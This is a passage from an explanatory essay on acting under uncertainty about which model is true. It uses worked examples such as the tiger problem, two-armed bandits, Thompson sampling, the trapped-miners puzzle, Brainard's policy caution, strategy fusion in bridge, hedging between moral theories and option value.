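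Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that agents may also turn down free information if they follow other decision rules, such as giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false. Wheeler reports the traditional Bayesian reply that the information in each supposed exception isn't actually free. This fits the match example, since testing the match used it up. It fits the prisoner less well, because looking itself does him no harm and the harm comes from what he will do with the result.

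When its assumptions hold, the theorem shows how to construct mismatches. Suppose that an observation gives information only about which candidate is true, and that making it requires giving up some reward. An agent that already knew which candidate was true would gain nothing from the observation, so making it is suboptimal in every candidate. An uncertain agent should still make it if the reward given up is less than the difference between the theorem's two sides. This produces an action mismatch, provided that the agent has no better observation to make instead.

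If the call is free, the mismatch is milder, because it affects the policy but not any single action. Calling is optimal in both candidates, since an owner who already knew whether there was wine would lose nothing by calling. But if the friend is wrong 10% of the time, doing whatever the friend says is optimal in neither, because it sometimes leaves good wine under water and sometimes drains a cellar with no wine in it.

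### The tiger problem

One observation is often not enough, and the agent then has to decide when to stop looking. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. In the original problem, everything restarts after the agent opens a door, with the tiger behind a random door. A version that ends when the agent opens a door is easier to begin with, because the true candidate stays fixed.

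An agent that knew the tiger was on the left would open the right-hand door at once and earn 10, and one that knew it was on the right would open the left-hand door. Listening is therefore optimal in neither candidate model. But an agent that considers both positions equally likely should listen, because opening either door has an expected reward of ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45.

Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. The probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door is still worth only 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent hears it on the left again, the probability rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. A sound from the left and a sound from the right cancel out, so the agent only has to track how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other.

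The table gives the results of listening until one side leads by a fixed margin n. The chance q of opening the safe door is 0.85ⁿ ÷ (0.85ⁿ + 0.15ⁿ). Each listen adds 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average to the lead of the tiger's true side, and that lead averages n × (2q − 1) at the end, so the average number of listens is n × (2q − 1) ÷ 0.7.

| Margin | Chance of opening the safe door | Average number of listens | Expected total for one round | Average per step if rounds repeat |
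|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.24 | 5.16 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 4.19 | 0.63 |

In a single round, the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, which has an expected value of 5.16. An agent that knew where the tiger was would get 10, so the value of perfect information is 4.84. Every sequence of sounds can occur in both candidates, so there is an action mismatch at each step where the agent listens.

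When rounds repeat, a margin of two is better. Waiting for a third sound on the same side makes a disaster rarer but delays the next reward. Kaelbling and colleagues solve the repeated problem, discounting later rewards, and find the same rule, which is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, they find that the margin has to be five.

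They also find that when exactly two steps remain, the agent should listen first, however sure it is of where the tiger is. If it opened a door first, the tiger would be placed again at random, and on the last step the agent would do best to listen, for a reward of −1, instead of opening a door at even odds. It would therefore listen once in either order. Listening first gives it information before it opens a door, at no extra penalty, and Good's theorem says that free information cannot hurt.

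### An agent that waits for ever

In the single-round tiger problem, the QMDP approximation produces the Bayes-optimal policy even though it overestimates the value of listening. It assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one step, so it values listening at −1 + 10 = 9, whereas the true expected return at the start is 5.16. If a door is safe with probability p, opening it is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100, which exceeds 9 only when p is above 109/110, or about 0.991. Since p is 0.970 when one side leads by two and 0.995 when it leads by three, an agent using QMDP listens until one side leads by three, as the optimal policy does.

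Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, describe QMDP as ignoring the observation model and finding the optimal values. The observation model is the set of probabilities that connect what the agent hears with where the tiger is. Because QMDP ignores these probabilities, it would also assign a value of 9 to listening with earplugs in.

Suppose the agent can also wait, which gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. Under QMDP, waiting is worth 0 + 10 = 10, because QMDP assumes that the agent will know by the next step which door is safe. By the same calculation, listening is worth 9, and opening a door is worth less than 10 unless the agent is certain which one is safe. So the agent waits. Since it learns nothing by waiting, the calculation is the same at every later step, and it waits forever. It earns 0, when it could have expected 5.16 by listening.

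A small penalty for waiting, such as 0.5, makes the outcome worse. QMDP then values waiting at 9.5, still above listening, so the agent keeps waiting and loses 0.5 at every step. Discounting later rewards doesn't help either, because it lowers the values of waiting and listening by the same amount.

### Exploring with actions that also pay

Listening at the door only gives the agent information, but in many problems the agent learns by trying an action that might also be the best one. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the POMDP framework doesn't separate informative actions from others, because in general every action both changes the world and reveals something about it. For example, stopping to ask for directions delays a robot's arrival, and driving on may reveal a dead end when the robot crashes.

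Suppose an agent plays two rounds, choosing one of two slot machine arms in each. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and otherwise pays nothing. The agent puts a weight of 0.45 on the risky arm being good. With only one round, the risky arm would be worth 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.47 on average, so the agent should choose the safe arm.

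With two rounds, it should try the risky arm first. If it pays, the weight on "good" rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.47 = 0.766, and another try is worth 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.766 = 0.66, which beats the safe arm. If it doesn't pay, the weight falls to 0.09 ÷ 0.53 = 0.170 and another try is worth 0.30, so the agent should switch to the safe arm. Altogether this policy is worth

0.47 + 0.47 × 0.66 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 1.045

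compared with 1 for playing safe twice and 0.94 for playing risky twice. The agent gives up 0.03 in the first round and gains 0.075 in the second.

| Policy | Value if the arm is good | Value if the arm is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky twice | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| Risky first, safe after a failure | 1.54 | 0.64 | 1.045 |

Each action in the best policy is optimal in one of the candidate models, since playing risky is right if the arm is good and switching to safe is right if it is bad. But an agent that knew which model was true would never play risky and then switch. If it knew the arm was good, it would put the failure down to bad luck and try again, and if it knew the arm was bad, it would never have tried it. So there is a policy mismatch, as with the 80% pump, but no action mismatch.

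When the weight w on "good" is between 0.4 and 0.8, the best policy on average is to try the risky arm and leave it after a failure, which is optimal in neither model. This policy is worth 0.64 + 0.9w, which is more than the 1 from playing safe twice when w is above 0.4. Below 0.4, the agent should play safe twice, as it would if it knew that the arm was bad. Above 0.8, it should play risky twice, even if the first try fails, as it would if it knew that the arm was good.

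A longer future makes exploring worthwhile at lower weights. With one round, the agent should try the risky arm only if w is above 0.5, with two rounds if it is above 0.4, and with three if it is above about 0.34. *Better Optimism By Bayes* likewise points out that an agent has little reason to explore if it discounts the future heavily, because it cares little about the later rounds where it could use what it learned.

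### Dual control

Engineers faced the same problem in controlling machinery. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed a theory of controllers that must steer a system while still learning how it responds. He called this dual control because each control setting must both keep the system near its target now and reveal enough about the system to keep it near the target later.

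Suppose a room is 4 degrees too warm and the label on its temperature knob has worn off. Each notch changes the temperature by one degree, but the owner doesn't know which direction is cooler and thinks both are equally likely. The owner sets the knob in whole notches at the start of each of two hours, and the penalty for each hour is the square of the error in degrees. An owner who knew the direction would turn the knob four notches and have no penalty.

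An owner who leaves the knob alone for both hours has a total penalty of 16 + 16 = 32. An owner who guesses a direction and turns the knob four notches has a penalty of 0 or 64 in the first hour, which also averages 32, and can correct any mistake in the second hour. The best plan is to turn the knob one notch. The room is then 3 or 5 degrees too warm, for an average penalty of ½ × 9 + ½ × 25 = 17, and the owner learns which way the knob works and can remove the whole error in the second hour.

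Control engineers call a move like this a probing signal. It is an action mismatch, because someone who knew the direction would turn the knob four notches, never one. The average effect of a notch is zero, so an owner who planned with the averaged model would conclude that the knob does nothing and leave it alone.

Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best controls by working backwards from the last step, as with the pump. The calculation is often too large to carry out, so engineers have devised many approximate dual controllers, some of which simply add a probing signal to an ordinary controller.

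### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a popular shortcut in reinforcement learning. It is posterior sampling with a new draw at every step instead of every episode. It takes little computation because it doesn't plan across candidates. It also has good theoretical guarantees in the classic bandit problem, where the agent chooses among several arms and learns only about the one it pulls.

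The method makes the agent explore because a doubtful candidate sometimes comes up in the draw, but it doesn't compare the value of the information with the reward given up to get it. In the two-round problem, the agent picks the risky arm 45% of the time in the first round. After trying it, the agent picks it again about 77% of the time if it succeeded and 17% if it failed. The total reward averages 0.997, slightly less than the agent would get by playing safe twice.

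Drawing again at every step is very slow in another chain example in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, where the agent starts midway between the two ends that might hold the reward. After each draw, the agent is equally likely to go left or right, and nothing it sees on the way changes its beliefs, so it wanders at random. If each end is 10 steps away, it takes 100 steps on average to reach one of them. The Bayes-optimal policy is to pick a direction and keep going, which reaches an end in 10 steps.

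The same paper tests the method on a real dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, a little over half of them edible. The agent sees each mushroom's features, such as its colour and smell, and can eat it or leave it. An edible mushroom earns 5 and a poisonous one loses 15. If the agent thinks a certain kind of mushroom is as likely to be edible as poisonous, eating one is worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 15 = −5. Eating one to find out is still worthwhile if more than two others of the same kind will follow, because each of those is worth ½ × 5 = 2.5 to an agent that knows whether to eat it. With Thompson sampling, the agent eats a mushroom of an untested kind half the time, regardless of how many more will follow or how much a poisonous one loses. Thompson sampling performed poorly in the experiments, and a method that planned ahead, accounting for how its beliefs would change, did much better.

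Like posterior sampling, Thompson sampling only takes actions that are optimal in at least one candidate model. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) shows that Thompson sampling can do very badly when one action gives information about many others. The clearest case is an action that reveals the answer but is never optimal itself.

Suppose there are 100 boxes. One gives a reward of 1 every time the agent opens it, and the others give nothing. There is also a ledger that identifies the right box, but reading it takes a round and gives no reward. Each candidate model has a different box as the right one, and reading the ledger isn't optimal in any of them, so Thompson sampling never reads it. It opens boxes at random, ruling out one at a time until it finds the right one. The right box is equally likely to be anywhere from the first to the hundredth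 it tries, so it wastes between 0 and 99 rounds, or 49.5 on average, while an agent that reads the ledger first wastes one.

This limitation does little harm in the classic bandit problem. Pulling an arm that couldn't be the best would reveal nothing about the others, so a Bayes-optimal agent pulls only arms that might be best, as in the two-round example. Any mismatch is in the order in which it pulls them.

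Russo and Van Roy propose a method that does use revealing actions. They call it information-directed sampling. It compares what an action is likely to lose with what it is likely to teach, by minimising the ratio

(expected loss in this round)² ÷ (information about which action is best)

An action's expected loss is how far it falls short of the best action on average. In the example, reading the ledger has an expected loss of 1 and yields log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of information, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 6.64 = 0.15. Opening a box at random has an expected loss of 0.99 and yields only 0.08 bits, because the box will almost certainly be empty, so the ratio is about 12. An agent using the method therefore reads the ledger first, then opens the right box in every later round.

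Information-directed sampling is still an approximation. Russo and Van Roy describe it as solving a one-round problem in place of a multi-round problem that is too hard, and the ratio doesn't depend on how many rounds are left. With one round left, reading the ledger is useless and opening a random box is worth 0.01, but the method would still choose the ledger. The Bayes-optimal policy reads the ledger only if there is time to use the answer, and otherwise it opens a box.

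### Stopping while still wrong

Once the owner of the warm room has turned the knob by one notch, they know which direction is right, and the mismatch ends. Arumugam and Singh point out more generally that after the agent has identified the true candidate, the Bayes-optimal policy matches the optimal policy for that candidate. They measure how hard a problem is to plan for by the number of steps that identifying the true candidate takes in the worst case. In some problems, however, the agent never identifies it, even with unlimited time and a sound method.

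Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can learn about it only by charging different prices. Each price is like an arm of a slot machine. Rothschild found that even a seller who always makes the best use of the evidence may never discover the truth. Economists later extended the result to wider choices of action.

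The safe and risky arms show why. Suppose the rounds now continue forever and each reward counts for 5% less than the one before. The agent learns nothing about the risky arm by playing the safe one. If it returns to the safe arm, its beliefs will therefore be the same in the next round, and so will its best action, so it will never play the risky arm again.

When should it leave? Consider a trial in which the agent plays the risky arm until failures outnumber successes by one. Let g be the average discount factor when the trial ends, counting it as zero if the trial never ends. For a good arm,

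g = 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8g²)

because the first pull either fails and ends the trial, or succeeds, so that failures then have two places to make up. The solution is g = 0.230. For a bad arm, 0.2 and 0.8 change places and the solution is 0.921. The discounted number of pulls is (1 − g) ÷ 0.05, which is 15.4 for a good arm and 1.57 for a bad one. Compared with playing safe, each pull gains 0.3 on average if the arm is good and loses 0.3 if it is bad. The trial therefore gains 4.62 in one case and loses 0.47 in the other, and it is worthwhile when

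w × 4.62 > (1 − w) × 0.47

which means that w has to be above about 0.093. Below that, a longer trial is no better, because it only adds further trials at even lower weights.

The agent starts with a weight of 0.45 on "good". When failures lead by one, the weight is 0.170, and the agent should keep trying the arm. When they lead by two, the weight is 0.049, and the agent should stop. If the arm is good, the chance that failures will ever lead by two is (0.2 ÷ 0.8)² = 1/16. In that case the agent plays the safe arm forever and earns 0.5 a round, although the other arm would earn it 0.8 on average. It remains 95% sure that the other arm is bad because it never tries that arm again.

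The agent has reasoned correctly, because at a weight of 0.049 another trial has an expected value of 0.049 × 4.62 − 0.951 × 0.47, or about −0.22. A more patient agent tries for longer before it gives up. If each reward counts for only 1% less than the one before, the agent stops when failures outnumber successes by three, and it abandons a good arm with a probability of 1/64. At 0.1%, it stops when the difference is five, and the probability is 1/1024. The probability stays above zero as long as the agent discounts future rewards.

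A Thompson sampler would not get stuck in this way. With a weight of 0.049 on "good", it would still play the risky arm about once every 20 rounds, so if the arm was good, it would eventually identify it as good. But at that point the arm is almost certainly bad, and each play of a bad arm would lose 0.3 on average.

Two of Rothschild's sellers who start with the same beliefs and face the same demand can settle on different prices if their first few customers happen to behave differently. Neither will then have a reason to try the other's price again.

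## Hedging with a safe compromise

Even when there is nothing to learn, an agent can have reason to do something that is optimal in no candidate model. It gives up the best result in each model to get a result that is tolerable in all of them, as "staying" did in Proposition B.2.

### The miners and the doctor

The standard example comes from Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) examines it at length. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking one sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

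| Action | Saved if miners in A | Saved if miners in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Blocking the shaft the miners are in saves all ten, and blocking neither saves nine. If p is the probability that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10p on average and blocking B saves 10(1 − p), so blocking neither is best when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. The rescuers should then block neither, even though they know that blocking one of the shafts would save one more life. This is an action mismatch, and the value of perfect information is one life.

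The case becomes a unanimity failure if the rescuers must first commit to either blocking a shaft or leaving both open, and only then choose which to block. Both candidate-optimal policies start by committing to block a shaft, while the Bayes-optimal policy starts by committing to leave both open. So unanimity failure can occur even when no further information is available.

Frank Jackson published a medical example in 1991, and Mason retells it in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug for John.

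### Doing what one knows is not best

Some philosophers hold that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, including those they don't know. Kolodny and MacFarlane call this objectivism. On this view, the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, so leaving both open is wrong, and the rescuers know that it is.

G. E. Moore, who held a view of this kind, accepted that people rarely know all the facts, but said they may still be justified in claiming they ought to do something if it is probably the best action. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this can't justify leaving both shafts open, because doing so has zero probability of being the best action. They also think following Moore's standard would be a mistake in other cases. Suppose a driver is approaching a blind intersection on a country road, and there is very probably no car coming. Speeding through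 is very probably the best action in light of all the facts, but the driver should still slow down.

They credit the diagnosis to Allan Gibbard. Knowing what is best in each possible case only ranks the outcomes, but a decision under uncertainty also depends on how much better or worse they are. If the driver risked hitting a puddle instead of a car, speeding through might be reasonable at the same odds. In Jill's case, suppose that a cure is worth 10, relief is worth 4 and death is worth −1,000. Drug B then has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 1,000 = −495, so Jill should prescribe A, which is worth 4. If the wrong drug merely had no effect, worth 0, B's expected value would be 5 and she should prescribe B instead, even though the ranking of the three drugs in each candidate model would be unchanged.

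A common reply to objectivism is that "ought" has two senses. The rescuers ought to block the shaft with the miners in it relative to the facts, since that is the candidate-optimal action for the true model, but they ought to block neither shaft relative to their evidence, since that is the Bayes-optimal action. The two claims don't conflict because they use "ought" in different senses.

Kolodny and MacFarlane aren't satisfied with this reply. Suppose the rescuers say they ought to leave both shafts open, and an adviser who knows where the miners are answers, "No, you ought to block A." The adviser seems to disagree with the rescuers, but if they are using "ought" in different senses, there is no disagreement.

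They also argue that two senses would not be enough. Imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but understands the flow of water better than the rescuers do. She knows that if they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide evenly, so nine miners will survive wherever they are. She also knows that leaving both shafts open will seal A and flood B, which saves everyone or no one. She tells the rescuers to block A. This is the best action given her evidence, though not given the rescuers' evidence or all the facts. A Bayesian can accept this easily, because a Bayes-optimal policy is always relative to somebody's candidate models and weights, and the adviser's models differ from the rescuers'.

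The miners case also raises a puzzle in logic. It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. But it is false that the rescuers ought to block A. It seems to follow that the miners are not in A, and the same argument shows that they are not in B. Yet we can't work out where the miners are from what the rescuers ought to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", isn't valid for sentences like these.

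On their account, what one ought to do depends on a body of information, and "if the miners are in A" temporarily adds to that information. In Bayesian terms, learning that the miners are in A would raise the weight on A to 1 and make blocking A the best action. If the miners are in A but nobody has found out, the weight is still ½. Giving up modus ponens is a drastic step, but a Bayesian can decide what to do about the shafts without taking a position on whether to give it up, because the calculation involves only the weights and the number of lives saved, not the word "ought".

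The blog post *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) discusses a related argument. Relative to the facts, the rescuers ought to block A or they ought to block B. Either way they would be blocking a shaft, so according to the argument they know that they ought, relative to the facts, to block a shaft, even though doing so would be irrational. The post rejects the step from "block A" to "block a shaft", because someone who blocks a shaft may block the wrong one and kill everyone. Taking that step is the same mistake as treating "skip the signpost" as a complete act.

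### Other rules that recommend the compromise

Leaving both shafts open doesn't show that the rescuers are maximising expected utility, because other rules lead to the same choice. One is the worst-case rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald defended for problems without known probabilities. Blocking a shaft could save nobody, while leaving both open saves at least nine. Savage thought this rule too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best result possible in the same circumstances. This rule also favours leaving both shafts open, because the shortfall is then always one life, while blocking the wrong shaft has a shortfall of ten.

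We can tell the rules apart by changing the probabilities. If the miners are in A with probability 0.95, an agent that maximises expected utility blocks A and saves 9.5 miners on average. The other two rules ignore the probabilities, so an agent following either one still leaves both shafts open.

Another test is to add a possibility in which the choice makes no difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the miners are in a third shaft, where they will all drown whatever the rescuers do. Leaving both shafts open still has the highest expected value, at 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 lives. But every action now saves nobody in the worst case, so the worst-case rule ranks them all equally. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that a possibility with the same outcome under every action should not change the preference between them. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*,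 reports that the economist Christopher Sims rejects worst-case rules for violating this principle.

Critics also object that the worst-case rule can let a very unlikely model determine the policy. Barlevy replies that the rule is meant for people who can't assign probabilities and so have no basis for calling the worst case unlikely. He regards the choice between this rule and the Bayesian one as a matter of taste.

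Some compromises show that an agent isn't maximising expected utility. Barlevy describes a hiker who has walked a mile into a dense forest, at right angles to a long straight road. He takes a nap and wakes up without knowing which way he came. He could walk a mile in any direction and then follow a circle around his starting point, and he would reach the road after at most 1 + 2π = 7.28 miles. A cleverer path guarantees that he reaches it within about 6.40 miles, the lowest possible maximum. According to Barlevy, this path doesn't minimise the hiker's expected distance under any beliefs about the direction of the road.

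### Choosing how strongly to act

The rescuers had only three options, but an agent can often choose how large an action to take. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) considered policymakers who are unsure how strongly their actions affect the economy.

Suppose that a government wants to raise output by 6. Spending u raises output by a × u, where a is 1 or 3 at even odds, and the loss is the square of the miss, (6 − au)². If a is 1, the government should spend 6, and if a is 3, it should spend 2. The average of a is 2, so the model with averaged parameters recommends spending 3. The expected loss is

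36 − 12 × E[a] × u + E[a²] × u²

where E means the average over the candidates. This is lowest at

u = 6 × E[a] ÷ E[a²] = 6 × 2 ÷ 5 = 2.4

since E[a²] = ½ × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.

| Spending | Loss if a = 1 | Loss if a = 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 144 | 72 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2.4 | 12.96 | 1.44 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 8 |

Why is it better to spend 2.4 than 3? The expected loss can also be written as

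(6 − 2u)² + u²

where the first term is the square of the average miss and the second is the variance of the result. Spending 3 makes the average miss zero. Spending slightly less adds almost nothing to the first term but noticeably reduces the second. At 2.4, output rises by 4.8 on average, so the government expects to fall short of its target, but the result varies less.

The Bayes-optimal choice, 2.4, is much closer to 2 than to 6 because mistakes are more serious if a is 3. Spending one unit too much or too little then misses the target by 3, which gives a loss of 9, whereas the same mistake gives a loss of 1 if a is 1. The Bayes-optimal choice is the average of the two recommendations weighted by these losses, (1 × 6 + 9 × 2) ÷ 10.

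Under the worst-case rule, the government should spend 3, because it then misses by 3 in either candidate model, and any other amount would miss by more in one of them. Unlike in the miners case, the worst-case rule and expected utility lead to different choices here even when the two models are equally likely. Barlevy shows that if the government didn't know whether spending raises or lowers output, the worst-case rule would have it do nothing.

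A Bayesian would also do nothing if the two directions were equally likely and the effect were equally strong in each. The owner of the overheated room with the worn temperature knob was in this position. With only one hour left, turning the knob u notches would have an expected penalty of ½ × (4 − u)² + ½ × (4 + u)² = 16 + u². This is smallest at u = 0, so the owner should leave the knob alone.

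Brainard's result is often summarised as advice to be cautious, but Barlevy warns that caution isn't always right. The result depends on what is uncertain and on how the uncertainties are related. Suppose that when a is 1, other forces will raise output by 6 anyway, and when a is 3, they will lower it by 6. The candidates now recommend spending 0 and 4. The other forces cancel out on average, so the averaged model still recommends 3, but the Bayes-optimal choice is

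u = (½ × 1 × 0 + ½ × 3 × 12) ÷ 5 = 3.6

The government should spend more than would be optimal in the averaged model, because the need to raise output is greatest in the candidate model where spending is most effective.

### When acting on the average is exact

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and Henri Theil identified conditions under which a decision-maker can replace every uncertain quantity with its average and still make the best decision. Economists call this certainty equivalence. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists the conditions: the loss function must be quadratic, the economy must be linear with a known structure, and the uncertainty must come only from additive shocks that average zero. According to the paper, most policy models made these assumptions until shortly before 2000, so uncertainty about future shocks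 did not affect the policies derived from them. Economists who wanted to explain why central banks change interest rates so gradually then returned to Brainard's work.

Suppose that the government knows that a is 2, but that an outside shock will raise or lower output by 2 at even odds. The candidates recommend spending 2 and 4. The expected loss is

(6 − 2u)² + 4

and no choice of u affects the 4. The best choice is therefore 3, as it would be if there were no shock. The amount spent also has no effect on what the government learns, because it can always find the shock by subtracting 2u from the change in output.

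Under certainty equivalence, replacing the shock with its average gives the best policy, which here is to spend 3. Someone who knew the actual shock would spend a different amount, so spending 3 is optimal in neither candidate model.

The quadratic loss condition also matters. If overshooting the target is three times as bad as undershooting by the same amount, the best choice is to spend 2.5. This overshoots by 1 or undershoots by 3, for an average loss of ½ × 3 × 1 + ½ × 9 = 6, compared with ½ × 3 × 4 + ½ × 4 = 8 for spending 3.

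### Strategy fusion

A planner can overlook a safe compromise if it scores the alternatives too generously. Bridge programs often choose a card by dealing the unseen cards at random many times and solving each deal as if all the cards were face up. They then play the card with the best average score. Frank and Basin (1996) analysed this kind of search in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* and identified an error called strategy fusion. The program combines the best plans for different deals into a single plan that no player could follow without knowing which deal was real.

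For example, a player can sometimes capture a missing queen by playing one way if the opponent on the left holds it and another way if the opponent on the right does. With the cards face up, the program always plays the right way, so it counts the trick as certain, but a real player has to guess. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) gives a hand in which this kind of search predicts winning all four spade tricks because it plays different cards in different deals.

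A program like this would handle the original miners case correctly, because each of the three actions settles the outcome. If the rescuers first had to decide whether to block a shaft, and only then which one, the program would make the same error QMDP makes when it skips the signpost. It would score blocking at 10 lives and leaving both open at 9, so it would choose to block and save only 5 on average.

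Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, formally define strategy fusion as a policy prescribing different behaviour in two histories that the player can't tell apart. In their example, the first player can leave and lose 0.6, or play rock, paper or scissors. The second player then chooses without seeing that move. Playing is worth 0 on average if both choose at random. But the program solves the game separately for each of the first player's moves and lets the second player pick the winning reply every time. It therefore values playing at −1 and leaves. The program overestimates what its opponent can do, whereas the planner in the miners case overestimates what it can do itself.

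Arjonilla and colleagues reduce the error by waiting several moves before they treat the hidden information as visible. Until then, their program has to choose the same action in histories that the player can't tell apart. They prove that waiting longer never increases the number of situations with strategy fusion, and that in a finite game, waiting until the end eliminates it. However, longer waits require much more sampling, and the number of such situations doesn't measure how much harm the errors do, since a single error in the miners case loses four lives on average. They tested the method on five games, including Battleship and a version of chess in which players see only some of their opponent's pieces. They report notable improvements, particularly in games where strategy fusion strongly affects play.

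### Hedging between moral theories

A candidate model includes a view of what outcomes are worth, so two moral theories can be candidates even if they agree on all the facts. Suppose a town council has money for one project and gives a probability of 0.6 to a theory on which only people matter and 0.4 to one on which only wild animals matter.

| Project | Value if only people matter | Value if only animals matter | Average |
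|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Nature reserve | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Clean river | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Cleaning the river is the best project on average, though neither theory ranks it first. Some philosophers would instead have the council follow only the theory it considers most probable, a rule known as "My Favourite Theory", and so build the clinic. Under this rule, the council would never clean the river, whatever the probabilities, because the rule only selects actions that are optimal under one of the theories.

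The same rule would work badly for the miners. If they were in A with probability 0.6, rescuers following the rule would block A and save six on average instead of nine. Its defenders must therefore justify treating moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about the facts. They argue that a life saved in shaft A counts the same as a life saved in shaft B, but that there may be no common scale for comparing the values of two moral theories.

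The table assumes such a scale, and the council's decision depends on it. Suppose we multiply every value in the animal column by k. The clinic is then worth 6, the reserve 4k and the river 5.4 + 3.6k. Cleaning the river is best only if k is between 1/6 and 13.5. Below that range the council should build the clinic, and above it the reserve. If nothing determines k, the average has no definite value, but the council can still follow its favourite theory because that doesn't require comparing the theories.

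Defenders also worry that averaging gives too much influence to theories with extreme stakes. Even if the council gave the animal theory a probability of only 1 in 1,000, averaging would require it to build the reserve whenever k was above about 9,000. Following the favourite theory prevents this, but it ignores the other theory entirely, even when the two are almost equally probable.

The favourite theory also depends on how the council counts theories. Suppose the view that only people matter comes in two versions, each with probability 0.3. They differ on whether it is ever right to lie, but they rank the three projects identically. Cleaning the river still has an average value of 9. But the animal theory, at 0.4, is now the most probable, so a council that follows its favourite theory would build the reserve instead of the clinic because of a disagreement about lying.

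## Keeping options open

An agent that expects to learn which candidate model is true may do best to delay its decision until then. It may even be worth giving something up to be able to wait, although an agent that already knew the true model would have no reason to wait.

### A deposit on a building plot

Suppose a developer can build flats on a plot of land. Next year, a railway company will announce whether it is opening a station nearby. With a station, the flats will make a profit of 12, and without one they will lose 8. The developer considers the two outcomes equally likely. Another buyer wants the plot, so the developer must build now, give up the plot, or pay a deposit of 1 that reserves it until after the announcement.

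| Policy | Station | No station | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 12 | −8 | 2 |
| Give up the plot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay the deposit, then build only if there is a station | 11 | −1 | 5 |

A developer who knew the station was coming would build at once, and one who knew it wasn't would give up the plot. Neither would pay the deposit, but paying it is best on average, so this is an action mismatch.

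The traveller in the signpost example took the detour to get information, whereas the developer will hear the announcement anyway and pays the deposit to be able to act on it. The deposit also differs from a hedge, because a developer who pays it ends up building all of the flats or none of them. A hedge would be something like a car park that earns 3 with or without a station, which is better on average than building the flats now but worse than paying the deposit.

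The gain from not foreclosing a choice before further information arrives is called option value. Let p be the probability of a station and c the deposit. Paying the deposit is worth 12p − c and building now is worth 20p − 8, so the deposit is the best choice when

c/12 < p < 1 − c/8

If the deposit is 1, the developer should reserve the plot only if p is between about 0.08 and 0.875. At even odds, the developer should pay any deposit below 4, because reserving the plot avoids a loss of 8 half the time.

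### When waiting is free

If the deposit were free and the flats were just as profitable a year later, waiting would yield 12 with a station and 0 without one. Waiting would then be optimal in both candidate models, so there would be no mismatch.

Delay usually has some cost, but that may not be enough to make waiting suboptimal in every candidate model. Suppose the deposit is free but the developer loses a year's rent, worth 1, by building later. Waiting then yields 11 with a station and 0 without one, for an average of 5.5, and is still the best policy on average. If there is no station, the developer never builds and so has no rent to lose. Waiting therefore ties with giving up the plot and is optimal in that model.

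*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives an example where the same is true. A project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, at even odds. An investor who waits one period will learn which, but future gains and losses count for less, say 10% less. Investing now is then worth ½ × 4 − 1 = 1, and waiting is worth ½ × 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 1.35. An investor who waits and learns that the project is worthless ends up with 0, the same as someone who never invests.

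For waiting to be optimal in none of the candidate models, it must cost something in the bad one too. It does, because the developer pays the deposit whether or not the station is built.

### Quasi-option value

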